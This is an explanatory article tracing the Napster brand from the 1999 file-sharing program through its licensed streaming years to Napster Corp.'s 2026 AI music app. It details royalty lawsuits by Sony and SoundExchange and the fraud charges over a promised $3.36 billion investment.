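# Napster's 2026 relaunch as an AI music app

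## Napster before the AI app, 1999 to 2025

Napster Corp., a Florida software firm, launched an app on 28 January 2026 in which people make songs by talking to chatbot "artists". A few weeks earlier it had shut down Napster's licensed subscription streaming service, which was similar to Spotify. The company had bought the Napster brand in March 2025, when it was called Infinite Reality, and changed its name that May.

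By then the name was about 25 years old and had gone through a bankruptcy and five sales. It first belonged to a free file-sharing program, which the record companies shut down through lawsuits. Later owners used it for a paid service that spent most of its revenue on music licences.

### The original Napster and the court case

Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker released the original Napster in June 1999. It was a free program for swapping songs as MP3s, a format that compresses a CD track enough to send it quickly between computers. Infinite Reality (2025) said in its press release about buying the brand that the program had 85 million users at its peak.

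*A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit appeal ruling that decided the program's fate, gives a good short account of how Napster worked. A user put MP3 files in a folder on their own computer and logged in. The program checked the files' format and sent their names, but not the music, to Napster's servers. The servers combined these names into one directory of the files available from users who were online at that moment. A search compared the words someone typed with the file names, which users had written themselves, sometimes with typing errors. When the searcher picked a song, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held it, and the searcher's computer copied the file directly from that one. The copying was therefore decentralised, but users depended on the central index to find out who had which songs.

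The labels (companies that finance, own or control recordings and license them) sued because most of the files in that index appeared to be copies of their recordings. Marilyn Patel, a federal trial judge in California, found that as much as 87 percent of the files might be under copyright and that more than 70 percent might belong to the companies suing. In July 2000 she ordered Napster to stop helping people copy the labels' music during the case. Napster appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in February 2001.

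The court held that Napster's users were infringing copyright directly. Those who listed files violated the labels' right to distribute their recordings, and those who downloaded them violated the right to copy. Napster claimed fair use, the rule in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. It argued that people were sampling songs before buying them, or fetching songs they already owned on CD. The court rejected the sampling argument because users kept a full, free and permanent copy, whereas the labels' own promotional clips ran for thirty to sixty seconds or expired. It rejected the CD argument because anyone who listed a track to reach it from another computer also offered it to millions of strangers. Napster also pointed to artists who gave their music away, but the labels had never asked the court to stop that sharing.

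The evidence on lost sales was weaker than the ruling might suggest. One survey for the labels covered only college students. Another study, by the head of the sales-tracking firm Soundscan, found falling album sales in college markets, but Patel had some doubts about its methods. Napster's expert concluded that file-sharing led to more CD sales than it displaced, but he had hardly supervised his own survey and Patel declined to rely on it. The appeals court did not need conclusive CD figures, however. It held that the labels were also entitled to build a market for paid downloads, which free copies of the same songs hurt regardless of their effect on CD sales.

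Napster never stored or sent songs itself, so the next question was whether it was liable for its users' infringement. A company is liable for contributory infringement if it knows of the infringement and materially helps it. Napster relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's video recorders, which protects makers of equipment with substantial lawful uses. The Ninth Circuit partly agreed and refused to infer knowledge of infringement merely from the design of a file-sharing system. But Napster had more specific knowledge, because the labels' trade association had notified it of more than 12,000 infringing files, some of which stayed available, and a document by Parker referred to users "exchanging pirated music". The court also found Napster probably liable for vicarious infringement, which applies when a company can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. Napster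 reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and its future revenue depended on a growing audience that came for the free songs.

These findings were about who would probably win, since no trial had taken place, and the court sent part of the injunction back to Patel. The court might also reach a different result on contributory liability now. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held in Cox Communications v. Sony Music that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service for infringement, meaning it induced the copying or tailored the service to it. Knowing about specific files and leaving them up, the main basis for the 2001 finding, would no longer be enough without proof of intent. The Cox holding does not concern vicarious liability.

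None of this could help the original Napster. It shut down in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. Its backer, the German media group Bertelsmann, later settled with Warner for $110 million, as Loynds (2026) recalls in *Who Owns Napster?*

### From Roxio to Rhapsody

Roxio, a software company, bought Napster's name and other intellectual property out of bankruptcy in late 2002 for $5.3 million. In 2003 it relaunched Napster as a paid service, built on a legal music service it had also bought. The business took in $111 million in its 2007 financial year but lost about $37 million. The electronics chain Best Buy bought it for $121 million in September 2008, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Napster acquired in $207m deal by $12.25bn-valued tech startup Infinite Reality*.

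Rhapsody, the next buyer, had opened in December 2001 as the first service to offer unlimited listening to a large library for a flat monthly fee. By July 2002 it had licences from all five major labels of the day, which mergers have since reduced to three (Universal, Sony and Warner). In October 2011 it announced that it would take over Napster. Neither side published a price, but Best Buy received a minority share in Rhapsody.

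*The truth about the Rhapsody-Napster tie-up* (Nieva, 2011) reports that Rhapsody had 800,000 subscribers at the time and Napster several hundred thousand. Napster had the bigger catalogue, 15 million songs against 13 million, but Rhapsody did not get the extra songs because each company had its own agreements with the labels. Buying the Napster name does not automatically bring the right to play music under it, so Rhapsody had to identify the missing tracks and add them itself.

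Rhapsody used the Napster brand abroad at first, then everywhere from July 2016. The Napster streaming service that closed around the start of 2026 was therefore Rhapsody under another name. Rhapsody also accounts for most of the history that Infinite Reality claimed in 2025 when it called Napster "the longest operating digital music service."

### How a licensed service pays, and why a small one struggles

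A recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the tune and words) and usually belongs to songwriters and their publishers. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a label. A streaming service needs permission for both.

A streaming service negotiates a contract for recordings with each label or distributor, and a label that dislikes the terms or has not been paid can withhold its catalogue. For compositions, US law provides a blanket licence to copy and distribute them digitally, and the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects the payments. The MLC has on file Napster's notice seeking this licence, in which Napster declared that it met the legal requirements. The blanket licence does not cover recordings, so a service that holds it still needs contracts with labels or distributors.

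A royalty is the money a service owes a rights holder for using its music. Contracts for recordings usually set it as a share of the service's revenue, often with a minimum payment that protects the label if the service cuts its prices. Suppose a service takes in $10 million in a month and its contracts give 55 percent of that to recordings. The pool is $5.5 million, and a label with 30 percent of the month's plays receives $1.65 million. The service owes publishers and songwriters royalties in addition to the $5.5 million.

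Under that arrangement, the music bill rises with revenue. Growth therefore does not make the music cheaper, but it can spread the other costs (engineers, apps, customer support, marketing) over more subscribers. A small service pays about the same share of its revenue for music as a large one and has to cover its other costs from what remains.

Napster's 2019 accounts show how little of its revenue was left after the cost of supplying music. RealNetworks, which had owned Rhapsody from 2003 to 2010 and kept a stake, became the majority owner again in January 2019 by raising its holding to 84 percent (RealNetworks, 2019). Lists of Napster's owners tend to omit this change, but it put the service's figures into a public company's results. From 18 January to the end of that year, RealNetworks reported, Napster had revenue of $106.3 million and a cost of revenue of $85.9 million, most of which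 was presumably royalties. Operating expenses were another $25.8 million, leaving an operating loss of $5.4 million. For every $10 of revenue, Napster spent about $8.10 on supplying the music and $2.40 on running the company.

In 2015 Rhapsody took in $200 million and lost $35 million, almost 70 percent more than it lost the year before, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Rhapsody's Losses Grow, Online Music Still a Trainwreck*. That came to about $65 of revenue and a $12 loss for each of its three million subscribers. Having more subscribers was not enough to make a service profitable at that point, since Spotify had four times as many in 2014 and lost an estimated $14 on each. But Spotify could raise more than half a billion dollars in a single funding round, while RealNetworks valued its 43 percent stake in Rhapsody at zero. Ingram concluded that online music worked only for a company like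 Apple, Google or Amazon, or for a telecoms firm that could treat it as a loss leader. Rhapsody was neither, and it had no obvious way to persuade investors to fund its losses for a decade.

The service's audience then shrank, though inconsistent counts of users and subscribers obscure this. Tubefilter (2025) says the service grew to around three million users after the 2016 name change, but Rhapsody already had three million *subscribers* before it. In December 2020 the service had just over 1.1 million paying subscribers and five million users in total, according to the chief executive of its next owner, quoted in *MelodyVR Issues Additional Shares For Napster Takeover* (Waite, 2020). Radio X gives a little more than one million *monthly active users* for the same date, which looks like the number of paying subscribers with a different label. For 2025, Infinite Reality gave no figure and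 mentioned only a "loyal global subscriber base".

A service of this type also collects from subscribers before it pays rights holders, so it always holds money that it owes to others. RealNetworks' accrued royalties and other short-term liabilities rose from $11.3 million at the end of 2018 to $77.3 million a year later, after it began including Napster in its accounts. Holding royalty money in this way is not improper, but a company short of cash could easily spend it on other things.

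### MelodyVR, Hivemind and Algorand

In August 2020 MelodyVR, a London-listed company that filmed concerts for virtual reality headsets, agreed to buy the service for about $70 million. The service was more than 400 times the size of MelodyVR, which in 2019 had revenue equivalent to $242,000 and a net loss of $19 million.

More than three fifths of the $70 million price was debt that MelodyVR took over from Napster. *Napster sold to MelodyVR in $70m deal* (Music Business Worldwide, 2020) breaks the price down into $15 million in cash, $11 million in MelodyVR shares and about $44 million in payments that Napster already had to make. Napster owed this money "primarily to various music industry entities", according to RealNetworks (2021). The owners and lenders therefore got about $26 million for a business with annual revenue of $113 million.

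Some of the $44 million may have reflected the ordinary lag between collecting money and paying it out. MelodyVR's *Acquisition of Rhapsody International, Inc.* (2020) suggests that part of it was more urgent, because the terms let Napster ask to draw on the buyer's deposit before the sale closed to pay certain rights holders. The same announcement put Napster's 2019 profit before interest and tax at $1.8 million, which is hard to reconcile with the $5.4 million operating loss that RealNetworks reported for almost the same period. Much of the difference is probably due to accounting, since RealNetworks' loss included a $4.3 million charge for writing down intangible assets from its own purchase of Napster. Without that charge, the loss was still about $1 million.

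MelodyVR completed the purchase at the end of 2020 and renamed itself Napster Group. In May 2022, Hivemind Capital Partners, an investor in digital assets, and Algorand, a blockchain company, bought Napster for an undisclosed sum. That September, the new owners hired Jon Vlassopulos as chief executive. He had run music at Roblox, the online game world, and much earlier had invested in the original Napster while working at Bertelsmann.

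Vlassopulos thought that charging for access to a giant catalogue had no future. He told Roberts in *Napster's new CEO has a big, crypto-based idea for the next phase* (2023) that he wanted to build a Roblox-like place where fans would buy songs, tickets and virtual merchandise, or "verch", with some cryptocurrency element. Roberts liked the ambition but called the plan a long shot because the brand meant nothing to young listeners. Axios reported in *The media platforms that just won't die* (2025) that several venture funds invested in Napster after 2022. The brand's British trading company, Napster Music Limited, went into liquidation in March 2023.

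### Infinite Reality buys the name

Infinite Reality was founded in 2019 and sold 3D websites, virtual events and avatars as "immersive" technology. It also owned the Drone Racing League, and said it spent around $800 million on acquisitions in 2024. In January 2025 it announced a $3 billion investment at a valuation of $12.25 billion, but it never received the money.

Its chief executive and co-founder is John Acunto. Adweek's *John Acunto*, a flattering speaker's biography, credits him with "five successful exits", meaning companies he built and sold. Before Infinite Reality he founded a social shopping platform called display and, earlier, a company that made social games about music. He sold technology to brands and creators and had some contact with music, but the biography does not mention him running a label or a licensed music service.

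On 25 March 2025 Infinite Reality announced that it had agreed to buy Napster for $207 million. At the time, Napster offered 110 million tracks in 34 countries. The buyer promised to turn it into "a social music platform that prioritizes active fan engagement over passive listening", with 3D spaces for virtual concerts and listening parties, where artists could sell merchandise and tickets and study data about their fans. The Associated Press reported in *Napster's CEO says the millennial favorite is entering a new era* (2025) that labels would also be able to sell there. Vlassopulos stayed on, and the plan resembled the one he had described in 2023, without the cryptocurrency. The plan relied on a licensed catalogue and artists who already had fans. It included AI only in software for customer service, sales and community management.

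The cash portion of the $207 million is not public. Infinite Reality and WSGR, the law firm that acted for Napster, announced only the total and did not say whether it included debts that the buyer took over, as the 2020 price had. Infinite Reality was a private company, so its shares had no market price. If it paid largely in its own shares, the $207 million depended on its $12.25 billion valuation, which came with the investment that never arrived. The price is therefore uncertain evidence of what the Napster brand was worth in 2025. The last sale with published terms had valued the whole business, net of its obligations, at about $26 million.

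### Touchcast, a new name and a new plan

In April 2025 Infinite Reality said it would buy Touchcast, a maker of AI video avatars, for $500 million. Jones Day's *Napster Acquires Touchcast*, a notice from the buyer's lawyers, describes "a stock-for-stock merger and certain cash payments", so Touchcast's owners took mostly shares. The cash amount is again undisclosed.

Touchcast's avatars hold a spoken conversation and answer questions on screen. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company built them on OpenAI's models, ran them on Microsoft's cloud and held 27 patents in AI and interactive video. Its co-founder and chief executive, Edo Segal, joined the buyer as part of the purchase. HumanX's speaker biography *Edo Segal* lists him as chief technology officer of Napster and former head of Touchcast. His background is in software for talking to machines. Acunto, who runs Napster, and Segal,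 who is responsible for its technology, both made public statements about the company's plans for music in 2026.

In May 2025, less than two months after promising a social music platform, Infinite Reality renamed itself Napster Corp., after the music service it had bought, and announced a business that had very little to do with music. A new division, Napster AI, would sell Napster Spaces, which put talking video agents on a company's website to help with sales, support or training. Digital Commerce 360 reported a free trial of 500 minutes of video chat and paid plans from $49 a month. Acunto said the company chose the name for the original Napster's "challenger spirit".

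Napster Corp. laid off staff in July but would not say how many. Its spokesperson attributed the cuts to overlaps between the companies it had bought over the previous 18 months, GamesBeat reported in *Napster (formerly Infinite Reality) lays off some of its team* (2025). That is plausible after so many quick acquisitions, but a company running out of money would give the same explanation, so it doesn't establish the reason for the cuts. The spokesperson added that hundreds of full-time staff remained, nearly 100 of them engineers.

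By then the company had brought out two more products. Companions are talking video chatbots, each with a face, a voice and a field of supposed expertise. The AI artists in the 2026 app are chatbots of this kind. Napster View is a small second screen that attaches to a laptop and shows the chatbot in 3D, so the user seems to be talking to someone beside the computer. In Napster's press release for the launch, Segal called these products first steps towards "the tech stack for the future AI-powered internet".

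Meanwhile, the streaming service still had monthly subscribers and owed the labels monthly payments. On 1 August 2025, Sony Music sued Napster over more than $9.2 million in allegedly unpaid royalties, Music Business Worldwide reported in *Sony Music sues Napster over $9.2M in alleged unpaid royalties*.

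## The royalties Napster did not pay

Sony sued in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (case 1:25-cv-06352). Sony Music's *Complaint* (2025) gives only one side of the dispute, but the largest part of the debt should be hard to contest because, according to Sony, Napster had acknowledged $6.8 million of it in writing five months before the suit.

### Four licences and a waiver letter

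Sony's companies licensed their recordings through four contracts with Rhapsody International, which still ran the Napster streaming service. Foundation Media, a Sony affiliate, signed the first in June 2011, and Sony's distribution company, The Orchard, signed another in April 2013. The main contract, for Sony Music Entertainment's own catalogue, took effect in April 2014. In 2019 Sony added a fourth for music that Rhapsody supplied to other companies' services.

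Infinite Reality signed a preliminary agreement to buy Rhapsody's parent company on 3 November 2024. Sony alleges that Rhapsody was well behind on its payments by then. Sony could also terminate the 2014 and 2019 contracts if Rhapsody changed hands. If Sony had done so, Infinite Reality would have bought a streaming service without the main catalogue of one of the three major labels.

Sony agreed to waive that right in return for a payment plan. In a letter of 5 March 2025, Rhapsody and its Luxembourg subsidiary acknowledged that they owed $6,787,466 and promised to pay it in four instalments. The first was due 15 days after the sale closed, the second 30 days after, the third by 31 May 2025 and the last by 15 January 2026. Rhapsody also had to pay its new monthly fees on time, or the whole balance would fall due at once.

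Sony's reasons for waiting are not public, but a sale probably looked like its best chance of getting paid. The buyer had announced a $3 billion investment in January, and ending the licences would have damaged a business that already could not pay.

The sale closed on 25 March 2025, which made the first three instalments due on 9 April, 24 April and 31 May. Sony alleges that Rhapsody paid none of them, and none of the monthly fees that came due after the sale either. The claim adds up as follows:

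| Part of the debt | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Balance acknowledged on 5 March 2025 | $6,787,466 |
| Monthly fees, February 2025 | $485,919 |
| Monthly fees, March 2025 | $474,181 |
| Monthly fees, April 2025 | $485,821 |
| Monthly fees, May 2025 | $492,878 |
| Monthly fees, June 2025 | $429,791 |
| Fees owed to Foundation Media | $70,150 |
| **Total before interest** | **$9,226,206** |

The five monthly sums total $2,368,590, an average of about $474,000. At that rate, the acknowledged balance equals about 14 months of fees. That fits Sony's statement that Rhapsody had failed to pay what it owed "for over a year", and suggests the arrears began around the end of 2023, or earlier if Rhapsody was making partial payments.

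The same average casts doubt on another of Sony's statements, that Napster was collecting subscription fees from "millions of paying users" during this time. If 55 percent of Napster's 2025 revenue went to recordings and Sony had 30 percent of the plays, revenue would have been just under $3 million a month. Both percentages are guesses, but that revenue would equal fewer than 300,000 subscriptions at $10 each, down from about 1.1 million in December 2020.

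### The copyright claim

On 20 May 2025 Sony formally notified Rhapsody that it had breached the 2014 contract and The Orchard's contract. Rhapsody had 30 days to pay and did not, so both contracts ended on 23 June. Sony's lawyers wrote that day to demand that Napster remove the recordings, and warned that any further use would be wilful infringement. Sony gave notice under the other two contracts at the same time and ended them on 25 July.

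Sony alleges that the Napster streaming service kept playing its music after the 23 June cut-off, even though Sony repeated its demand on 18 July. Sony attached a list of recordings and music videos it said it had found on the service after the cut-off. Music Business Worldwide reported that the list included songs by Britney Spears, Justin Timberlake and Miley Cyrus.

At the monthly average, ordinary licence fees from 23 June until the lawsuit would have been only about $600,000. Sony can ask for much more because copyright law lets a court award statutory damages without proof of actual loss. These are set per infringed work, regardless of how often each work was played, and normally range from $750 to $30,000. For wilful infringement the cap is $150,000 per work, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026) notes in its coverage of another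 Sony case.

Sony gave no total for this part of the claim, and news reports gave two different ones. The Quietus' *Sony Music Launches Lawsuit Against Napster Over Unpaid Royalties* multiplied the 240 songs on Sony's list by $150,000 and got $36 million. Music Business Worldwide put the maximum at $37.5 million, which implies 250 works, although its article also counts 240 tracks and does not explain the other ten. They could be music videos, but that is a guess.

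Both totals assume that a court would find every infringement wilful and award the maximum each time. Without a finding of wilfulness, damages for 240 works would be between $180,000 and $7.2 million. The maximum could rise, because Sony called its list illustrative and said it would add to it. If the service did keep streaming the music, Sony's letters of June and July would make it difficult for Napster to argue that it did not know the licences had ended.

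The copyright claim also matters because, if Rhapsody had no money, it would be Sony's only route in the case to the assets of Rhapsody's parent company, Infinite Reality. Sony brought its contract claims, which cover the $9.2 million, only against Rhapsody and its Brazilian subsidiary. It sued Infinite Reality for vicarious infringement, a doctrine the Ninth Circuit applied to the original Napster in 2001. Sony argues that Infinite Reality, as Rhapsody's sole owner, had the power to order Rhapsody to stop and profited from letting the infringement continue.

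Sony also sued up to ten unnamed officers and employees of Infinite Reality for allowing the streaming to continue. A similar case suggests that such a claim can at least get past the early stages. In that case, Sony accuses the streaming company Slacker and its parent LiveOne of withholding millions in fees and using its music after the licence ended. In February 2026 a judge in the same New York court refused to dismiss the claims against their chief executive personally, according to Bloomberg Law's *Slacker CEO Fails to Personally Escape Sony Music Copyright Suit* (2026).

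Sony's case against Napster was still open at the end of January 2026, when the new app came out. Since then, there appear to have been no public reports of an answer from the defendants, a ruling or a settlement.

### Sonos Radio

Napster was already facing a lawsuit over older royalties when Sony sued. In its *Complaint for Underpayment of Statutory Copyright Royalties* (2025), dated 16 June, SoundExchange asks a federal court in California to order Napster and the speaker maker Sonos to pay at least $3,423,844.41. SoundExchange is a non-profit that collects royalties from internet and satellite radio and passes them on to performers and recording owners.

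The claim concerns Sonos Radio, a free, ad-supported service that Sonos launched in April 2020 for owners of its speakers. Napster provided the music. US law gives radio services where listeners cannot choose individual songs a statutory licence to play any commercial recording, so they do not need a contract with every label. They must report what they play and pay SoundExchange at rates set by a panel of copyright royalty judges. Sonos held the licence, and Napster handled the reports and payments as its agent.

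SoundExchange says Napster filed its reports and paid on time for two years. Then, in May 2022, Hivemind and Algorand bought the company, and the reports and payments stopped, though the music kept playing. That August, a Napster employee said the person who used to handle the process had left in May. The reports and payments still had not resumed when Sonos replaced Napster with the streaming company Deezer around April 2023, though staff turnover might explain a few of the missed months.

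SoundExchange has the right to audit services that use the licence, and it announced an audit of Sonos Radio in January 2023. In October 2023, its auditor, Armanino, reported $2,272,574 in unpaid royalties for 2020 to 2022, plus $384,463 in interest. Sonos and Napster also owed the $59,473 cost of the audit, because the rules make the licensee pay for it when the underpayment is 10 percent or more. According to SoundExchange, neither company objected to the findings.

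They paid part of the debt. The royalties still in dispute cover October 2022 to April 2023, so the payments seem to have covered earlier months. The claim still exceeds the audit's $2.7 million total, partly because it includes the first four months of 2023, which the audit did not cover. Late fees of up to 1.5 percent a month also increase the claim. By the time SoundExchange sued, they would have added up to 45 percent to a royalty due in December 2022.

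In September 2025, Sonos asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it had never been responsible for paying the royalties (Lidgett, 2025, *Sonos Seeks Exit In $3M Royalties Suit By SoundExchange*). SoundExchange argues that Sonos is responsible as the licence holder and that each company is liable for the full amount.

Sonos also relied on a ruling made a month earlier, on 7 August, by a federal judge in New York. In *SoundExchange, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), the judge held that copyright law authorises SoundExchange to administer the licence and its royalties but not to sue over them. SoundExchange appealed. In December 2025 Hernán Vera, the judge in the Sonos case, paused the case because of that appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sonos Gets SoundExchange Royalty Suit Pause for Sirius XM Appeal* (2025). If the New York ruling stands, SoundExchange cannot pursue the claim,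 whether or not Sonos and Napster owe the money.

The pause is the latest reported step in the case. No ruling on the debt or settlement appears to have followed, and it is unclear from public reports whether the appeals court has ruled.

### Smaller labels and songwriters

Smaller companies had complained about Napster before either lawsuit. Complete Music Update's *Labels considering pulling catalogues from Napster over late royalty payments* (2025) cites a Billboard report from that January in which at least half a dozen labels and distributors said Napster was paying them late. The delays ranged from a few months to more than a year, and some of the companies were considering withdrawing their music.

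One person told Billboard that Napster had long blamed its late payments on trouble raising funds. This is an odd explanation because a subscription service collects its subscribers' money before the royalties fall due, so Napster had probably spent that money on something else. The reports did not include the amount Napster owed these companies. The Sony and SoundExchange claims total about $12.65 million, and Napster's full royalty debt was presumably higher.

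Songwriters and publishers went unpaid too. The MLC, which collects their royalties, ended Napster's blanket licence for compositions on 24 August 2025. The MLC (2025) told its members that Napster had failed to pay for April 2025 and had not corrected this within 60 days of a warning. The notice dates the warning to June 2024, which must be a mistake for June 2025, since Napster could not yet have owed money for April 2025. Once the licence ended, Napster needed permission from the owners of each song to make and distribute digital copies in the US. It kept the streaming service open for another four months.

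### Did the problems "come with the acquisition"?

When asked in January 2026 whether Napster planned to pay the major labels the royalties it owed, Acunto said that "the problems that we have with the labels came with the acquisition", according to Rolling Stone India's *Napster Is Doing AI Music Now* (2026).

This is correct for most of the known debt. The Sonos Radio dispute concerns music the service played up to April 2023, almost two years before Infinite Reality bought Napster, and SoundExchange did not sue Infinite Reality. The smaller labels complained two months before the sale closed. Rhapsody had acknowledged 74 percent of Sony's $9.2 million before the sale.

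About a quarter of Sony's claim, the $2,368,590 in monthly fees, fell due after the sale. Some of that is for music streamed under the previous owners, in February and most of March. The fees for April, May and June, when Infinite Reality owned Napster, come to $1,408,490, or 15 percent of the claim. The April 2025 bill, over which Napster lost its blanket licence for compositions, also dates from Infinite Reality's ownership.

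The new owner was also in charge when Rhapsody missed all three instalments and, if Sony is right, when the service streamed Sony's music without a licence. The alleged infringement all took place after the acquisition and could cost several times as much as the unpaid fees.

Infinite Reality almost certainly knew about the older debt when it closed the deal. Rhapsody negotiated the waiver letter because of the sale, and the first two instalments depended on the closing date. The trade press had also covered Napster's late payments in January. Rhapsody still owed Sony the same amount after the sale, because a change of owner does not cancel a company's debts.

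The acknowledged balance was about 3 percent of the $207 million that Infinite Reality said it was paying for Napster. A buyer with billions in new funding could have paid it immediately. Rhapsody missed even the first instalment, 15 days after the sale, which suggests that its new owner was short of cash, though it might have chosen to spend its money elsewhere.

Rolling Stone India reported that Acunto said in the January 2026 interview that the company would look to repair its relationships with the major labels "at some point", but then said it had no real interest in having them. He did not say whether it would pay the royalties.

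## The $3.36 billion investment that never arrived

The $3.36 billion investment that Infinite Reality announced in January 2025 was supposed to come from one man, Charles Cole of Mooresville, North Carolina. On 11 June 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced fraud charges against him. They allege that he used forged bank records to obtain 239 million of the company's shares, about a quarter of the total, without paying for any of them. The same day, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Cole and his lawyer, Torben Welch of Utah. No court has yet tested the allegations, and Cole is presumed innocent.

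### From a $1 billion bond to a $3.36 billion promise

In mid-2024 Infinite Reality was trying to raise about $350 million and hired a Long Island broker to find investors. The broker introduced Cole and some of his associates that August, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2026). They first offered a bond supposedly worth $1 billion in exchange for $350 million of shares. The company collected the bond in Manhattan, and Cole spent the next few weeks trying and failing to turn it into money.

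The bond may have been the payment for an earlier funding round. Sacra's *Infinite Reality*, a profile on an investor-research site, lists a July 2024 round in which the company sold $350 million of shares at a $5.1 billion valuation. The amount matches the bond's, and the dates are close. If the bond was the payment, the July round brought in no cash either. Neither prosecutors nor the SEC make this connection.

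Cole then offered to invest billions directly. Prosecutors allege that he gave the company a document listing an income of $50 million a year and a net worth of $800 million. In another, signed under penalty of perjury, he claimed to have billions available for the investment, more than his listed net worth. On 4 September 2024 he signed a subscription agreement, a contract to buy newly issued shares, for $500 million.

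On 20 September the company received a letter, apparently from a Swedish asset manager, stating that Cole had 49 billion euros (about $55 billion at the time) in "immediately spendable cash". The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Cole helped create the letter earlier that day. On 24 September he set up two Wyoming companies with no operations, Beacon Heart and Heart of Humanity. Beacon Heart agreed on 25 September to buy shares for $350 million, and on 27 September Heart of Humanity agreed to pay for shares with a $2.5 billion bond.

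The terms kept changing. In November Heart of Humanity agreed to buy about 98 million shares for $1.65 billion, and in March 2025 it signed for another 51 million. Dividing the sums in the indictment by the SEC's share counts gives the price that Cole promised each time:

| Date of agreement | Buyer | Shares | Promised payment | Price per share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 September 2024 | Cole | 44,824,142 | $500 million | $11.15 |
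| 25 September 2024 | Beacon Heart | 44,871,794 | $350 million | $7.80 |
| 20 November 2024 | Heart of Humanity | 98,236,493 | $1.65 billion | $16.80 |
| 10 March 2025 | Heart of Humanity | 51,212,973 | $860 million | $16.79 |
| **Total** | | **239,145,402** | **$3.36 billion** | **$14.05** |

The price more than doubled between September and November. Infinite Reality's stated valuation depended partly on this price, even though a buyer who does not intend to pay can agree to any price.

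### The imitation bank

When the September payments did not arrive, the company pressed Cole for them. In November 2024 he allegedly replied that he had more than $11 billion at an investment bank in Malaysia, but that the bank could not send money to Infinite Reality's American account. He offered to help the company open an account at the same bank and to pay the money in there. The bank exists, but the SEC alleges that neither Cole nor Infinite Reality ever had an account with it.

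Prosecutors allege that Cole and a co-conspirator used offshore servers to host a copy of the bank's website where visitors could log in to fabricated accounts. Infinite Reality also received forged bank letters. The first, dated 9 November, said Cole could transfer the full $3.36 billion two days later. Within a week, a second letter said "routine server maintenance and upgrades" were delaying a transfer of about $860 million.

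On 20 November the company received a welcome email that, according to the SEC, Cole had written that day. The email linked to the imitation site, where executives logged in and saw what appeared to be a funded account. Around the same date, the company signed the $1.65 billion agreement with Heart of Humanity.

Welch's assurances also mattered. That month the company received a letter he had written in June on his law firm's letterhead, stating that Cole controlled about $55 billion through a company called Avranoc. Welch wrote that he had traced the money to the sale of a $459.5 billion bond collection. One supporting document came from a "Special Intelligence Service", which does not seem to exist and whose address was that of a large Masonic temple in Washington.

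The company also received a July 2024 video in which Welch logged in to the website of "Titan Financial" and read out a balance of $55 billion. The SEC alleges that the site was not connected to any legitimate financial institution. Both the letter and the video predate Cole's introduction to Infinite Reality, so he presumably obtained them for some other purpose.

In mid-December 2024, Infinite Reality issued 187,932,429 shares, then more than 20 percent of its stock, to Cole and his two companies. It had heard that $860 million was in its Malaysian account, that the rest was on its way and that Welch would soon confirm this in writing. In his letter, dated 18 December, Welch wrote that deposits made or ordered in Malaysia totaled $2.5 billion and that Cole had agreed to send another $860 million to an American bank. The company had therefore issued the shares without receiving any money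 it could spend.

The American transfer did not arrive either. On 5 February 2025 Cole emailed the company that he had made three transfers to an escrow account at Welch's law firm, and Welch replied to everyone, "This is correct." Later that month Welch confirmed that more transfers were in progress. The company eventually agreed to receive the $860 million in its Malaysian account instead. On 10 March Cole showed the company a screenshot of the deposit from the imitation site, and Heart of Humanity signed the last agreement. The company issued those shares in April.

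To win its case against Welch, the SEC has to show that he knew his statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. For most of the statements, it alleges that he did not check. That is a less likely explanation for the escrow email, because Welch or his firm controlled the account and could see that Cole had sent nothing. Welch testified to SEC staff that the $55 billion in the video was not a cash balance. The SEC treats this testimony as evidence against him because he did not say so in the video.

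### What Infinite Reality told investors

Infinite Reality was reporting the investment as complete by the end of 2024. According to Sure Ventures (2025), a London-listed fund with an indirect stake in the company, Infinite Reality told investors in a December 2024 presentation that it had raised $3 billion and was valued at $12.25 billion. The company announced the investment publicly on 8 January 2025 (Investing.com, *Infinite Reality secures $3bn, valuation hits $12.25bn*, 2025).

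In a press release reprinted in MarTech Series' *Infinite Reality Raises $3 Billion; Moves Valuation to $12.25 Billion*, the company announced the "closing" of the round, which normally means the deal is complete. It did not name the investor and described him only as someone with interests in technology and real estate. Amish Shah, a co-founder, called the deal "pure equity", with no debt. Michael Sullivan of the Ashcroft Law Firm said in a statement for the investor that Acunto's commitment to letting customers own their data had impressed him. Prosecutors and the SEC do not mention Sullivan or his firm.

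Going by the dates in the indictment, the agreements in force that January totaled $2.5 billion. The company may have added the $860 million in Welch's December letter to get $3.36 billion, then rounded down.

Road to VR's *Immersive Web Company Infinite Reality Raises $3 Billion From a Private Investor* noted that it was unusual for an individual to invest so much, and estimated that only the 1,000 or so richest people in the world could afford it. Cole claimed to hold $55 billion in cash, which would have put him near the top of that group.

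The $12.25 billion valuation, more than double the $5.1 billion of the previous July, also depended on Cole. Investors usually value a private company by multiplying the price per share in its latest deal by the total number of shares, so the price Cole agreed to pay set the value of everyone else's shares, at least on paper. At that valuation, $3 billion buys 24.5 percent of the company, which is close to the stake he ended up with.

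Such a number can spread into other companies' accounts, as it did at Sure Ventures. Sure Ventures had invested in a fund that owned part of Landvault, a maker of virtual worlds that Infinite Reality bought in July 2024 for $450 million, paid entirely in shares. After discussions with auditors, the fund raised the value of those shares to match the $12.25 billion valuation, minus a 20 percent discount because they were hard to sell. In its annual results, Sure Ventures (2025) cited Infinite Reality's "US$3bn cash" and reported that its own net asset value per share had risen by 113 percent. The cash did not exist, but the fund had no easy way to find that out and was still asking the company for more financial information in September 2025.

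In March 2025, an Infinite Reality spokesperson told Forbes that the $3 billion was "in an Infinite Reality account and is available to us", and that the company was "actively leveraging" it. Slashdot's *Napster Said It Raised $3 Billion From a Mystery Investor* quotes these statements from a Forbes investigation published that November. Infinite Reality bought Napster for $207 million that March and missed the first instalment of Napster's debt to Sony in April.

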